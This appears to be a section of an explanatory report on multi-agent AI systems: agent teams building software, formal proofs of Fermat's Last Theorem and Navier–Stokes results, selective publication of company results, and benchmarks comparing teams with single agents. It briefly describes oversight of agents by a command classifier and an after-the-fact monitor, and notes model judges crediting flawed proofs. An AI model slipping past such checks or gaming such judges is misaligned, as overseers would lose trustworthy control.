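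In early 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a larger group of agents to build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared Cursor's old and new systems on another project, rebuilding the database program SQLite. The new system, which had better coordination, produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost. It added a version control system made for agents. Lin also discusses failures that occur at 1,000 saved changes per second.

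Cursor compared two ways of coordinating agents on the same task. The results suggest that much of the overhead in early systems came from poor design and could be avoided. But both systems used large groups of agents, so the saving doesn't show that either was better value than one agent.

### Proofs by dozens to thousands of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They took 11 days, wrote about 6 billion tokens and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

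The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of mathematical statements and links each one to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents can search the graph for unproved statements that are ready for work. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't edit the same text, and plain-language descriptions help them find results they can reuse. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, people and agents can work on its projects side by side.

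This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that agents need a shared record of the project. It is a weaker measure of Prove2Me's value, because the platform also made Lean run faster and the later agents started with some finished work. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run that used general tools instead of the specialised platform. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts without direction from a researcher.

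| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Human direction | Occasional priorities | None during the run |

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first and wrote a third as many tokens, but it differed in more than the number of agents. It used a newer model and started with the necessary definitions, a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), and 47 smaller results from the first run. Any of these differences could account for much of the reduction in tokens, while the larger team of agents probably explains more of the speedup.

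When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the final design, each agent had its own virtual machine.

OpenAI used an even larger group, about 10,000 agents, for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, also from September 2026. The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of work for one agent at the same pace. A single agent, however efficient, would be too slow for someone who wants such a proof within a week. The result can't show how much work the agents duplicated, or whether 1,000 agents would have needed fewer tokens in total.

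Formal mathematics avoids much of the trouble in Yan's Flappy Bird example. A statement in Lean fixes exactly what an agent must prove and what other agents may assume, which leaves few implicit decisions that could conflict. Lean rejects wrong proofs, so they waste tokens but can't enter the final result. The solver-verifier loops for olympiad problems lacked this guarantee, and their model judges gave too much credit to some flawed proofs.

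### Which results companies publish

Companies choose which projects to write about, and they rarely publish blog posts about those that produce nothing. The failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem are public knowledge because a later attempt succeeded. Without a count of all large runs, including failures, nobody can estimate how often such projects succeed.

Customer stories have the same problem. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for businesses, reports that the software company Intercom's customer-service agent resolves up to 86% of cases, and 51% on average before customisation. Another success, at the security company Tines, involved collapsing a complex process into a single agent, so these stories don't consistently support using multiple agents. The guide also praises the availability of the support system at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but availability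 measures how often the system is running, not how often it is right.

Some figures are also repeated without the conditions they were measured under. The 90.2% gain came from one research system on one internal test. The business guide repeats it as a general claim that multi-agent systems outperform single agents by 90.2% on complex tasks with several independent directions. Other research systems could gain far less, and outsiders can't rerun the test to find out.

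Anyone can download the compiler or the first Fermat proof and test it. Such tests can confirm what the agents made, but not whether a smaller team would have made it for less money.

Commercial interests also affect the advice. Anthropic charges for tokens, so it earns more when customers use more agents. Its warnings against unnecessary subagents go against that interest, at least in the short term, so they are somewhat more credible than its praise for teams of agents. Cognition's advice matched its own product both in 2025, when Devin relied on a single agent, and in 2026, after Cognition had added others.

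Company reports also describe very different amounts of human checking. The business guide gives the example of a data-analysis system that sends some results to a senior analyst before anyone uses them. In the second Fermat run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Carlini had no person reviewing the agents' code as they worked and was uneasy about the result, warning that people who see tests pass tend to assume the job is done.

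### Recent tests that include the missing control

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell systems in which a lead agent can start subagents on its own. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the independent evaluation company Vals AI, compared such teams with single agents on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. It made four comparisons, testing GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each at medium and maximum reasoning effort.

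The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent. Their scores differed significantly from the single agent's only for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Neither model showed a clear difference at maximum effort. The three other differences may be real but too small for the test to detect, though a small gain would be hard to justify at several times the price. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve results, but a developer should also consider paying for more reasoning by one agent.

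Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found a much larger benefit on open-ended problems. They compared the result from agents that shared a folder to the best result from the same number of agents working separately. This baseline is demanding because it assumes that someone can always recognise the best attempt. It also isolates the effect of communication better than a single-agent baseline would, because both groups have the same number of agents.

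On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it took four times as many independent agents to solve as many tasks as a communicating team. With Sonnet 4.6 and up to 33 agents, teams solved 8.0% of tasks and independent agents solved 4.6%. The advantage grew with team size, and teams reliably solved some tasks that no single agent solved.

Teams of four communicating agents also did better than independent agents on two research-style problems. The first was packing irregular shapes tightly, where communicating Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for independent agents and a previous record of 0.894. The second was writing the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. Communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

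These tasks differ from the debates in which communication added little. An agent that discovers how a puzzle works, or finds a smaller program, has something new that the others can test and build on. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when computation was limited or when the task had no clear measure of progress. The compiler project and the Fermat proofs had ample computation and a reliable check on each step, so communication is most likely to have helped in work like this.
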